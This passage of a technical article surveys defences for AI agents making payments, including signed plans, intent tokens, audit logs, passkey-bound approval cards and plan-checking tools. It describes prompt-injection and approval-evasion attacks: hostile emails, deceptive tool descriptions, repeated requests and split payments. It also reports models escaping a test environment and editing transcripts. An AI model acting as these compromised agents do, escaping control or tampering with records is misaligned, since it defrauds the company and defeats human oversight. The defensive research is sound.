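Another test, closer to the invoice example, covered 85 cases in which the attacker left the intended financial tool in place and tried to change the payee, amount or other arguments. Without NCS, the attack succeeded in every case with GPT-4o-mini and in 51.8 percent with DeepSeek-Chat. The rate for GPT-5 Reasoning was 9.4 percent, but that model produced a valid call in only 12 cases, and the attacker controlled two-thirds of those. With NCS, the rate was zero for all three models.

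The signature probably contributed little to these results. Weng and colleagues also tested Progent, a defence in which a model writes a policy that limits each task to the tool calls it needs. With Kimi 2.6, Progent and NCS both stopped every unauthorised call. The benchmarks test attacks on the planner's inputs, and any strict, correct list of permitted actions helps against those. The signature becomes important when someone can edit the list.

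On 30 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, NCS reduced the attack success rate from 20.0 to 0.0 percent. Without attacks, the agents' utility score fell from 49.0 to 40.5 percent, and the number of fully completed tasks fell from five to four. The lower score is a considerable drawback for office work in general, but it should matter less for routine payments, where the company already knows the steps and can send a failed payment to a clerk.

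The company has to trust the people who sign, the security of their keys and the code that runs the checks, but it doesn't have to trust the planner, the provider or a relay. If someone signs the wrong amount, NCS will enforce it. The method also requires someone to know the steps beforehand, and Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended work such as research and coding.

### Signed intent tokens

A company with many different workflows may not want staff to sign each task. Most companies already have an identity provider, a service that issues signed tokens allowing programs to act for users. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard, such a token often works for anyone who holds it and covers a broad permission such as making payments. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, proposes a narrower "intent token" for one agent at one step of a registered workflow. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format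 for signed tokens.)

Goswami (2026), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, an Internet-Draft, specifies what the identity provider checks before it issues a token:

1. The agent is in the register.
2. A digest of the agent's current prompt, tools and settings equals the registered one.
3. The agent may carry out this step, and any earlier steps that the workflow requires, including human approvals, are complete.

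The token normally expires after five minutes. It also identifies the agent's key, which the agent uses to sign its request to the tool, so a thief can't use the token alone. The third check runs only if the request turns it on, so a company that relies on approvals would have to make it mandatory.

For the invoice plan, the bigger weakness is that the token describes the agent and the step in more detail than the payment. The example token in Goswami's paper names the workflow, the step and the agents involved, but contains no digest of the tool's arguments, so a similar token for `pay` would not fix the amount. The identity provider could add one, but it would then need some way to determine which arguments the user wanted.

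The checks also depend heavily on a library that runs inside the agent's program. This library computes the agent's digest and reports which steps are complete. To show that it is genuine, it sends a digest of itself, which is weak evidence because a modified library could send the original's digest. Goswami describes attested hardware as optional, but it seems necessary for payments unless the company runs the library where the agent can't change it.

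A hostile email does not change the registered prompt, tools or settings, so an agent influenced by it would still pass the second check. The token can keep that agent from skipping an approval or using another agent's permissions. Goswami reports that a prototype blocked all the threats it was tested against, adding less than 2 milliseconds of delay, but leaves the detailed security evaluation to a later paper. The technology is also unsettled. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a competing protocol, lists Goswami's draft as one of four from early 2026 that each address only some aspects of agents' identity and permissions.

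### Records for later

Signatures and tokens can prevent a payment if the executor refuses to act without them. Other systems only produce evidence. *HDP* (2026), for example, describes a signed record of how a person's authority passed from one agent to the next. The record uses the canonical form from RFC 8785 and covers the whole chain of delegation, but *HDP* does not claim to enforce any limits. After the payment to Aster Paper has gone through, an auditor could use the record to find out who asked for it.

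Such records are of little use if the people or agents under investigation can edit them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Some agents had tried to forge, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

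Brömme proposes that a company keep its own records but send digests of important events to a log outside the agents' control, such as a public blockchain or an independent timestamping service. To save money, the company can combine many digests into one and publish only that. If somebody later edits the stored invoice plan, its digest will no longer match the one in the log.

A match proves that the plan existed in this form by a certain time, but not who wrote it or whether the logging software recorded events accurately. If a relay changed the plan before the company logged it, the log will contain the hash of the altered plan. Entries can also appear out of order, since network delays and fees affect how quickly a blockchain accepts them. Brömme suggests numbering the events and linking them in a hash chain, as Faramesh does with its log.

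If the company runs the log, an outsider still has to trust the company's administrators. Invoice plans are fairly predictable, so if the log is public, someone could hash plans with likely suppliers and amounts until one matched the published digest. Including a long, secret random value in the hashed object prevents this.

An outside log can also prevent a payment, but only if the executor looks up the digest before paying and stops when it doesn't match. The executor then has to wait until the log has accepted the entry, which is no problem for a payment that waits all weekend. This check protects against an administrator who controls both the database and the gate's key.

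*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines prevention with evidence. A gateway signs a decision to allow or deny each action, and a recorder adds signed events to a hash chain. Only one component, the effector, has the credentials to change anything. It must receive the recorder's signed confirmation before it acts, so a payment, for example, can't go through without leaving a record.

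Afterwards, a program checks the whole record. Among other things, it confirms that the gateway allowed every action, that nothing happened after a refusal, and that the hash chain is intact. It issues a certificate only if every check passes. The certificate comes too late to stop the payment it describes, but the company can require it before the next task begins.

The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. It rejected all the records that Rhodes and Kang had tampered with and none of the unaltered ones, though they point out that this follows from how the checks work. The guarantees fail if an attacker obtains the gateway's or the recorder's key, or if another program has credentials for the bank, which would let it pay without creating a record. If the gateway's policy allows payments to any supplier, a payment to the wrong supplier can also receive a valid certificate.

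### The anchors on the invoice plan

The table compares the anchors in three situations. In the first, a relay replaces the account number before the plan reaches the company. In the second, an intruder edits the plan in the company's database after approval. In the third, a hostile email leads the planner to write 12,000 euros instead of 1,200.

Only the steps signed in advance stop all three, because they alone fix the content of the payment before the planner starts. A signature from the user's own passkey can do something similar at the moment of approval, if the user reads the plan carefully. A company that can't specify its tasks beforehand can sensibly use a provider's signature or an attested relay until the plan reaches it, and the gate's signature from then on. It still needs other checks for the third situation.

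| Anchor | Who holds the key or record | Relay changes the account | Intruder edits the stored plan | Planner writes 12,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest sent with the plan | Nobody independent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Gate's signature | The company's gate | Missed | Stopped | Missed |
| Provider's signature | The model provider | Stopped | Stopped if the executor verifies it again | Missed |
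| Attested relay | The hardware holds the key, and the client stores the measurement | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| Running the model again | A verifier with its own access to the model | Often caught, if the verifier checks this plan | Often caught, if the verifier checks the stored plan | Usually missed |
| Steps signed in advance | A member of staff | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Intent token | The identity provider | Missed unless the token covers the arguments | Missed unless the token covers the arguments | Missed |
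| Outside log | An independent log operator | Missed | Found later, or stopped if the executor checks the log first | Missed, but on record |
| Proof of Execution | The company's gateway and recorder | Stopped only if the gateway's policy forbids it | Stopped only if the gateway's policy forbids it | Stopped only if the gateway's policy forbids it |

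## Approval that is tied to one exact plan

The accounts manager's approval can also anchor the invoice plan if it comes from somewhere the agent can't reach. Many approvals are weaker evidence than they look. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect an action. An attacker who has taken over the agent must still be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs.

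Common kinds of approval fail at least one of these conditions. If the agent asks in a chat whether to pay and waits for a "yes", anyone who can write in that chat can answer. Kodathala and colleagues give an example from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 red-team study by Shapira and colleagues. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the answer came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. A request sent to the manager's phone avoids this problem, but if the agent writes the text, the manager approves the agent's description rather than the payment itself. A one-time code isn't tied to a particular payment, so an agent that receives the code can use it for a different one.

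### Payment codes tied to an amount and a payee

Banks faced a similar problem when customers began paying online. EU law requires strong customer authentication for remote electronic payments, which means proof from at least two independent sources, such as a password and a phone. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, adds a rule called dynamic linking. The payer must be able to see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. A thief with the code for paying 1,200 euros to Aster Paper therefore can't use it to send 12,000 euros or to pay someone else.

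For a batch of payments, Article 5 ties the code to the total amount and the specified payees. If the accounts department paid two suppliers in one batch, somebody could apparently move 500 euros from one supplier's payment to the other's without changing the total or the payees. A digest of a plan with both payments would reveal the change because it covers each amount.

Article 5 also requires payment companies to protect the integrity of the information that the payer sees. This reflects the computer security principle "what you see is what you sign". Kodathala and colleagues point out that the principle fails whenever the display belongs to someone who benefits from a mismatch between what is shown and what is signed. The usual remedy is a trusted path, in which trusted code draws what the person sees and nobody else can change it on the way. An AI agent, however, often draws its own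 approval requests.

### The invoice payment in Agent Step-Up

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU) to test what each part of a good approval contributes. They claim no new cryptography. A gateway on a separate machine holds the credentials for payments and other consequential actions, and the manager's phone holds a passkey, a private key that signs only after its owner unlocks it.

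ASU approves one tool call at a time. For the invoice, the company's policy could allow the two lookups without asking and require approval for `pay`. By then the executor has replaced `$2.account` with an actual account number, so the manager doesn't have to approve a variable. The payment would then go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the `pay` call to the gateway, with an explanation if it likes.
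2. The gateway converts the call into a canonical descriptor Δ, which contains the tool, the arguments and their types, every recipient, the user, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation. It then computes the digest h = H(κ(Δ)), where κ is the canonical form from RFC 8785.
3. The gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only an approval number.
4. The manager opens a page that the gateway serves directly to the phone. The page shows a card drawn from Δ.
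5. If the manager agrees, the passkey signs a challenge c = H(κ({tag, h, id, n, g})). Here id is the approval number, n is a nonce, and g is the digest of a standing permission, if the manager grants one.
6. The gateway verifies the signature. When the agent returns with the approval number, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored descriptor. If the agent sends different arguments this time, nothing runs.

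The gateway takes a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer the agent's first request and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature, not counting network delays.

The card for the invoice might look roughly like this:

```text
PAY 1200 EUR to "account-0031"
Tool: pay
  arg.account:  "account-0031"  [account]
  arg.amount:   1200            [amount]
  arg.currency: "EUR"           [currency]
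  arg.urgent:   false           [boolean]
Requested for: clerk-17, session s-208

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED)
  Paying invoice 4471 from Aster Paper.
```

Kodathala and colleagues designed the card so that an agent can't hide or disguise part of the action. The card makes invisible characters visible, lists every recipient in the title and warns about recipients the user hasn't dealt with before. Argument names that the agent supplies appear only in their own section, with a fixed prefix, so they can't be mistaken for the gateway's labels. The explanation is collapsed by default.

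A manager looking at the invoice card could still approve a payment to the wrong supplier. Aster Paper and invoice 4471 appear only in the agent's explanation, and few managers know a supplier's account number by heart. If the supplier name in the invoice had been changed and `find_account` returned another known supplier's account, the warning about new recipients would not appear either. The company should make the invoice number an argument of `pay` and have the gateway add the account holder's name from the company's own records.

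A manager who approves many similar payments can tick "allow similar" to create a standing permission, which ASU calls a grant. The gateway writes the grant, and the passkey's signature covers it. Every argument, including the account, must keep its approved value, except amounts, which get an upper limit, and free text, which gets a maximum length. The grant also expires and has a maximum number of uses. In its guidance on agents, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, because approving every future operation of one type removes human oversight from all of them.

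Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that an approval system should have:

1. Someone who controls the agent can't read, forge or answer the approval, reuse it, or cover up what the approver sees.
2. The signature covers the digest of the action that runs.
3. Each approval has a nonce and an expiry time, and permits at most one execution.
4. Trusted code draws the whole card except the agent's labelled explanation, and two different actions never produce the same card.
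5. Anyone with the approver's public key can check that the approver's device signed this action.
6. A grant covers only actions that match every approved argument, apart from those it leaves open within a limit.
7. An agent can't obtain approval by asking again and again.

The last property is the one that ASU achieves least well.

### Proofs and their assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol by modelling it in Tamarin, a program that either proves a statement about a security protocol or looks for an attack that breaks it. The agent in the model is fully hostile and can open any number of sessions. All 53 statements, or lemmas, gave the expected result. The researchers expected some lemmas to fail because they describe weaker designs, or ASU without one of its assumptions.

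Tamarin proved that an approval can cause at most one execution, whatever the approver does. The proof that an action runs only if a person approved it depends on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the device can register the first passkey.
- The page that requests the signature shows the same action that the passkey then signs.

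When the researchers dropped any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. For example, if the manager relies on the explanation, the agent can describe one payment and request another. The signature still covers the requested payment, so an auditor would find a valid approval for a payment the manager never meant to approve.

The third assumption is needed because a passkey signs a challenge without displaying it. The manager sees only the gateway's page, so a dishonest gateway could show one payment and get a signature for another. ASU moves the display away from the agent, but the company must still trust whoever runs the gateway.

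One weaker design replaces the passkey's signature with a message authentication code. This would break only the fifth property, because the gateway would hold the same key as the phone. The code may be acceptable for internal payments, but it is poor evidence in a dispute. In another, the agent wrote the text on the card. The signature was valid and covered the right digest, but Tamarin still found an attack on the approval because the person had read something other than what they signed.

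### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers and no human participants, so their results show what a design makes possible, not how often a real manager would notice a problem. They ran each test through several versions of the same gateway, each lacking certain properties, and counted an attack as successful only if its effect appeared in a simulated record of payments, emails and other actions.

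The 27,108 scripted trials covered 28 variants of attack by a compromised agent. In some, the agent waited until after approval to change the arguments, reuse the approval, extend a grant to a new recipient or swap the file behind an approved path. These attacks always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, and never succeeded against ASU. This is unsurprising, since ASU runs only the stored action, but it confirms that the software works as designed.

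The effect of grants depended on the approver. Without grants, every message to a new recipient produced an ordinary card, and an approver who sometimes missed small differences let the attack through 20 percent of the time. Allowing grants reduced this to zero, because a grant can't change the recipient. With a careless approver, however, grants raised the attack's success rate from 30 to 70 percent, because one click on a grant also approved later actions.

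A second set of tests used 609 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The agent requested the injected action but described it as the one the user wanted. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against an approver who compared the displayed action with the user's task, and against one who believed the agent's text whenever it appeared.

| What the approver sees | Compares the action with the task | Believes the agent's text |
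|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount, from trusted code | 5% | 18% |
| Full ASU card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Full ASU card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

Kodathala and colleagues treat the fall from 54 to 3 percent as an upper bound on the benefit, because the approver who compares is better than any person at checking the whole card against the card that the user's task should produce. The remaining 3 percent came entirely from actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. In the banking tasks, which are closest to the invoice, the rate fell from 67 percent to zero.

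An approver believed the agent gained nothing from the full card until the researchers removed the explanation. It therefore seems sensible to leave the explanation out for payments. The manager loses some context, but the gateway can supply the invoice number and supplier from records that the agent didn't write.

Dynamic linking would require the display to show only the payee and amount, which is enough to catch many attacks on bank transfers. It is less suitable for other actions because, for example, an injected email can have an unwanted subject, text or additional recipient that those two fields leave out. In tests with truthful descriptions and an approver who sometimes missed details, attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time when the display showed only the two fields and 6 percent when it showed the full card.

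### Language models as approvers

Some coding agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies in this role, using 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious. The models, mostly recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, made 6,120 decisions.

In one case, the agent sent a report to the user's boss, as requested, but added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw the trusted card. Across all the attacks, the models refused 30 percent of the time with the description and 98 percent with the card. Every model improved with the card, and even the one with the lowest refusal rate there, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, went from 13 to 90 percent.

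The rate without the card is low mainly because a description that leaves out the hidden recipient gives the approver nothing to object to. Some attacks had exactly the same description as a harmless request, so a better model would not solve the problem.

The models were weakest on visible but plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They caught 88 percent of these from the card. For the invoice, the gateway could catch most such changes more reliably by comparing the account number with the one on file.

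The card also led the models to refuse 16 percent of harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The messages used placeholders such as "report placeholder" instead of real content, and 88 of the 103 refusals cited a placeholder as the reason. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2 percent. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92 percent if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

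These models did about equally well with and without the agent's explanation on the card, unlike the simulated approver who believed the agent. This is reassuring about current models, but it doesn't show how people would do. The requests were also few and written by hand, so an attacker who adapted to a particular model could be more successful.

### What the phone adds, and repeated requests

The researchers also tested a version that displayed the trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or signature. It worked as well as the phone in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 comparisons on the scripted attacks. The other three differed only because this version didn't offer grants.

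The second device brought no measurable benefit, but the tests could hardly have shown one, because the simulated attacker controlled the agent and never the computer's display. A separate phone would help if an intruder could change that display. The phone also produces the signature that an auditor can verify later. A company should decide whether to buy phones based on those two advantages, since the measured attack rates provide no reason to buy them.

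Repeated requests remain a serious weakness. In one test, a compromised agent sent up to 30 different harmful requests in a session to get the approver to accept one. The attack always succeeded when requests were unlimited. ASU allows only one pending card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials. These figures depend on assumptions about how often an approver makes mistakes, but each additional request is another chance for a mistake, and the limits only reduce the number of chances.

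Asking about fewer actions might keep the approver more alert. In a simulation where each request made the approver more likely to approve the next one, attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the system asked about every action. They succeeded in 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions it no longer asked about. The best policy changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation doesn't show how often a system should ask.

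An agent may also avoid a request for approval by splitting a large payment into several small ones. In the tests, this always worked when the policy applied only to each payment separately, and never worked when the policy also limited the total over a period.

### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two signed authorisations called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may make this purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay. Earlier AP2 documentation used the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

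Suppose the company orders paper from Aster Paper through AP2. Aster Paper first signs a checkout, which lists the goods and the price. The agent prepares both mandates, each tied to a hash of that signed checkout, and passes them to a "trusted surface" that shows them to the user and gets a signature. The trusted surface must run ordinary deterministic code and may not use a language model. Aster Paper checks that the hash in the mandate matches its own checkout before completing the sale.

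ASU has no equivalent of the seller's signature. The signature is useful because an agent that misread the price couldn't change it in the signed checkout. It doesn't help if the agent chooses the wrong seller, because that seller can sign a checkout too, and a validly signed purchase may still be one the user didn't want.

This procedure applies to purchases made when the user is present. When the user is absent, AP2 relies on open mandates, in which the user signs limits on acceptable purchases together with the agent's public key. The agent later signs the actual purchase, and the seller and payment companies check that it stays within the limits. The user's signature covers a range of purchases, much like a grant in ASU, so the protection depends on how narrow the limits are.

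The specification forbids the agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't use one authorisation for several purchases. But it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a compromised agent would ignore the rule. Kodathala and colleagues found a related problem in Google's sample code, where a spending limit covers the total only if the developer stores and adds up earlier payments. Otherwise, two payments each below the limit can both pass even if their total exceeds it.

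AP2's signed fields held up well in testing. The sample approval card was weaker because it showed a name the seller chose, while the mandate was tied to the seller's identifier, so two sellers could look the same to the user. The real trusted surface should show something that distinguishes them.

### Microsoft's action-bound approval

In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source controls for agents. Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows* describes the toolkit's basic approval step, which pauses a risky action such as a large transfer, notifies a person, and resumes or refuses the action depending on their answer. A later architecture decision record, ADR 0030, specifies how to tie that answer to one action.

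According to Kodathala and colleagues, ADR 0030 uses a digest of the whole action and permits one execution per approval. It is "fail-closed", meaning the action doesn't run if a check fails. A language model's output can't replace a required human approval. In their tests, the software refused every action whose arguments had changed after approval. They considered ADR 0030 the strongest of the outside designs they examined.

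The toolkit has two limitations, both of which the project acknowledges or leaves out of scope. It writes decimals in Python's format instead of RFC 8785's, so a program in another language would have computed a different digest for three of five sample numbers. This mismatch would block a genuine action but would not let a false one through. The toolkit also accepted 50 pending requests at once, because it leaves request limits to the application that uses it.

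| | ASU | AP2 | ADR 0030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | One complete tool call, or a grant with limits | One signed checkout and its payment, or limits on later purchases | One complete action |
| Evidence of the approval | Signature from the approver's passkey | Signed mandates | Entry in a hash-chained log, without the approver's signature |
| What the person sees | Card that the gateway draws on a phone | Trusted surface without a language model | Whatever the application that uses the toolkit displays |

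For the invoice, the most important difference between ASU and ADR 0030 is the evidence each provides of the manager's approval. A bank that wanted proof would have to trust the company's log under ADR 0030, but under ASU it could check the passkey's signature itself. The Internet-Draft *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a standard format for such evidence, in which the approver's key signs the action's hash, a nonce and a period of validity.

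The approval features built into agent frameworks often fail to tie an approval to the exact action. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks and could measure this in eight. Three passed, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, which stops if the arguments have changed. Google's ADK protected the action except from someone who could edit its stored sessions. In the other four, including LangGraph and Pydantic AI, someone could change the action after a person had approved it. None of the ten produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

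## Tracing what influenced the planner

Suppose someone at Birch Office, another of the company's suppliers, sends an email claiming that Birch now collects payments for Aster Paper. The email is in the prompt when the planner writes the invoice plan, so the planner puts `Birch Office` into step 2. The real planner wrote this plan, so its hash and signature pass verification, and the executor pays the wrong supplier.

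A record of where each piece of text came from might also miss it. The planner may have copied `Birch Office` from the company's own supplier list, but it chose that name because of the email. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) separates the provenance of bytes from the provenance of influence. If hostile text leads a model to pick a tool, the choice comes from that text, even if the tool's name came from a trusted register.

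Influence is hard to reconstruct afterwards because a model normally reads its whole prompt at once. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, points out that text in one part of a page can change how the model treats every other part. Nobody can then trace an action to the content that prompted it. The paper's system instead plans one page element at a time, and ordinary code keeps the log of earlier steps. Some of its model calls still read larger chunks of the page, so hostile text can affect which chunk the model works through, but those calls can't propose an action.

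### Planning before reading untrusted text

An email can't influence a planner that never reads it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea with two models, as *SPA* explains. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, such as the invoice, but can't change the program. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against each tool's policy. The policy for `pay` could require that the account number come from the company's own records. Protecting values therefore depends on someone writing a correct policy for every tool.

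Tool descriptions can also influence a planner, and outside developers often write them. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrated this on IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each app in isolation. They installed two fare-calculating apps, and the description of one contained an instruction to leave out the other. The planner left it out, so the user saw only one fare.

Their own system, ACE, keeps these descriptions away from the planner:

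1. A model reads only the user's request and invents "abstract apps" that would be useful for it. Each has a name, a description, and types for its inputs and outputs.
2. The model writes an abstract plan with these apps in a restricted form of Python.
3. Another model matches the abstract apps to installed ones, which gives a concrete plan. It considers each pair separately, so one app's description can't rule out another app.
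4. Ordinary code checks whether the concrete plan would send information to an app that isn't allowed to have it.
5. The executor runs each app in its own container, with only the data and permissions it needs.

For the invoice, the abstract apps might be an invoice reader, an account finder and a payment sender. The executor treats whatever an app returns as data of the declared type. In the fare example, one app returned a sentence containing instructions instead of the fare the plan expected. ACE reported a type error for that app and still showed the other app's fare.

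ACE ran no attacker's app in any of the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection through tool results. It used the expected app in 60 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the models. InjecAgent does not check whether answers are correct. On a LangChain benchmark that does, ACE got 80 to 100 percent of tasks right with GPT-4o. Both results come from models that are now old, and ACE handles only single requests. Li and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the information check, because Python's behaviour is too complex to analyse completely.

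A malicious app can still get into the plan if its description fits the task. On Agent Security Bench, ACE ran an attacker's app for this reason in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues don't count these as security violations, which is reasonable for the benchmark. But a payment app with an accurate description would get in the same way and could then steal the money, so the company still has to control which tools it installs.

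*SPA* replaces Python with a much smaller plan language. A plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, send text to a quarantined model, display something to the user, branch or loop. It can't do arithmetic or build strings from templates, so a checker can read every dependency directly from the plan. The planner runs once per request, and the request ends if a check fails, because a planner that kept revising its plan in response to the checker could eventually find a harmful plan that passes.

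The checker gives every value a label for confidentiality (C) and one for integrity (I), meaning how far the company trusts it. Information may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s).

Confidentiality and integrity labels prevent secret data from going to a tool that lacks clearance for it, and untrusted data from going to a tool that requires trusted input. A value derived from several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. Labels also propagate through conditions. If the plan pays only when the invoice contains a certain word, the payment depends on the invoice, even if its account and amount don't.

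Suppose the company gives the invoice low integrity and its own records high integrity, and requires high integrity for everything that goes into `pay`. In the original plan, step 2 looks up the supplier named in the invoice:

```text
I(supplier) = low
I(account)  = min(I(supplier), I(records)) = min(low, high) = low
```

The checker rightly rejects the plan, although the account number comes from the company's records. The plan passes if the planner writes Aster Paper directly into step 2, because the name then comes from the clerk's request and has high integrity.

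Many useful plans have no such alternative. On AgentDojo, the flow check lowered task completion from 53.0 to 29.0 percent in runs without attacks. It stopped about 53 percent of all runs, typically because a plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input. It also reduced successful attacks from four in 949 runs (0.4 percent) to none.

The flow check is worth keeping for payments because an outsider could choose the account number even when the plan's steps are right. In these figures, planning first seems to provide nearly all the protection, and the check seems to add too little to justify its drawbacks. But the attack works mainly by putting instructions in tool results, which the planner never reads, so it provides less evidence about the danger of outsiders choosing values.

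*SPA* also covers influence that carries over from one request to the next. In its example, a user has an agent read an invoice on Monday and on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday." If the stored invoice goes into Tuesday's prompt, a hostile line in the invoice can change the new plan. *SPA* shows the planner only a description of each stored result, and the executor retrieves the content later with its original labels. On a version of AgentDojo split into several requests, later plans retrieved the right result about 90 percent of the time when one was available. The flow check again lowered task completion, from 62.5 to 35.3 percent.

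In *SPA*'s tests, hiding the installed tools from the planner, as ACE does, cut completion from 53.0 to 14.1 percent, even without the flow check. The drop occurred because about three-quarters of the runs failed when the software tried to match invented tools to real ones. The planner was GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, so a stronger one might do better. A company with a few tools it wrote itself has little reason to hide their descriptions.

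### Comparing each call with an isolated plan

An agent can read untrusted text and choose its own actions, rather than follow a fixed plan, while software compares those actions with a plan that the text couldn't influence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines prompt injection by comparing the real agent with a reference agent that only executes such a plan. At each step, the real agent can either follow the plan or make an injected call.

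*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) puts this comparison into practice. An isolated planner reads the user's request and the tool definitions and writes a set of expected calls. The agent then works normally, and the software checks each call before it runs.

In the first stage, plain code compares the call with the expected set:

- If the tool and arguments match an expected call exactly, the call runs.
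- If the tool isn't in the set, the code blocks the call.
- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, the call goes to the second stage.

In the second stage, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless, as when one model writes `last_week` and the other writes `lastweek`. The judging model receives the user's request, the expected calls, the proposed call and the agent's stated reason for it.

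On InjecAgent, with DeepSeek-V3.2, PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8 percent to zero. The 72.8 percent baseline is artificially high because Gong and Deng had told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output. This was a fair way to test PlanGuard without help from the model's own resistance to injected commands, but an ordinary agent would be less vulnerable.

The first stage alone wrongly blocked 27 percent of harmless cases in one part of the benchmark and 38 percent in the other, while both stages together wrongly blocked 1.49 percent overall. No task completion rates are reported, so it is unclear how much useful work the agent still did.

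The first stage alone also stopped every attack, so the second stage served to reduce false alarms. This probably reflects the benchmark, in which the attacker usually wants the agent to call a tool that the user's task doesn't need. An attack on the invoice payment would use the expected tool, `pay`, with a different account. The isolated planner can't know Aster Paper's account number, so even a genuine payment would fail the exact match and depend on the model's judgement. Gong and Deng acknowledge that this problem arises for requests such as "Pay the bill in the email", where the planner can confirm that the user wants a payment but has no values to compare.

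The second stage is also less isolated than the first because it reads the agent's arguments and reasoning, both of which hostile text may have influenced. Gong and Deng argue correctly that an attacker would struggle to fit a persuasive message into a date or currency field, but the body of an email has plenty of room. The reference is also a set with no record of what has already run, so a second identical payment would match as well as the first. The company would need a separate single-use check.

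*SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, starts with a document that contains the real payee's account and an instruction to send an additional "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool, and both account numbers come from the same document, so tool names and sources are not enough to tell the two payments apart.

Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into an Intent Graph. Each node is an expected tool call, and the links between nodes show which calls must come first. Every argument has one of three bindings, which specify where its value should come from:

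| Binding | Meaning | Example for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Literal(c) | A fixed value from the user's request | `amount` must be 1200 |
| Field(u, k) | The value of field k in the result of step u | `account` must be the `account` field from `find_account` |
| Output(u) | Something in the result of step u, but the graph can't specify which part | A deadline somewhere in the text of an email |

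A tool call passes the first layer if it matches exactly one step that is due and every argument has the expected value. It then runs without another model call. Like a plan template, the graph specifies only the source of the account number, which solves PlanGuard's problem. The graph also catches a repeated payment, since a completed step is no longer due.

All other calls go to a second layer, which gives each one a score between 0 and 1:

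S = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

A language model estimates whether the action is necessary for the user's task, while simpler methods supply the other values. SIEVE approves an action that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

These weights are too permissive for payments. `transfer_money` has the highest risk, 1, but this lowers the score by only 0.1. If relevance and source both score 1 and the model rates the payment's necessity at about 0.86 or higher, SIEVE approves it without asking anyone. A company could instead require a person's approval for every payment that fails the first layer.

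Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentDojo and AgentLure. In AgentLure, the agent has to work out what to do from documents and messages, and attacks look like part of the task.

| | AgentLure, no defence | AgentLure, SIEVE | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, SIEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 33.1% | 5.94% | 11.99% | 0.34% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 100% | 97.5% | 89.69% | 87.63% |
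| Tasks completed under attack | 47.5% | 43.8% | 81.67% | 86.43% |

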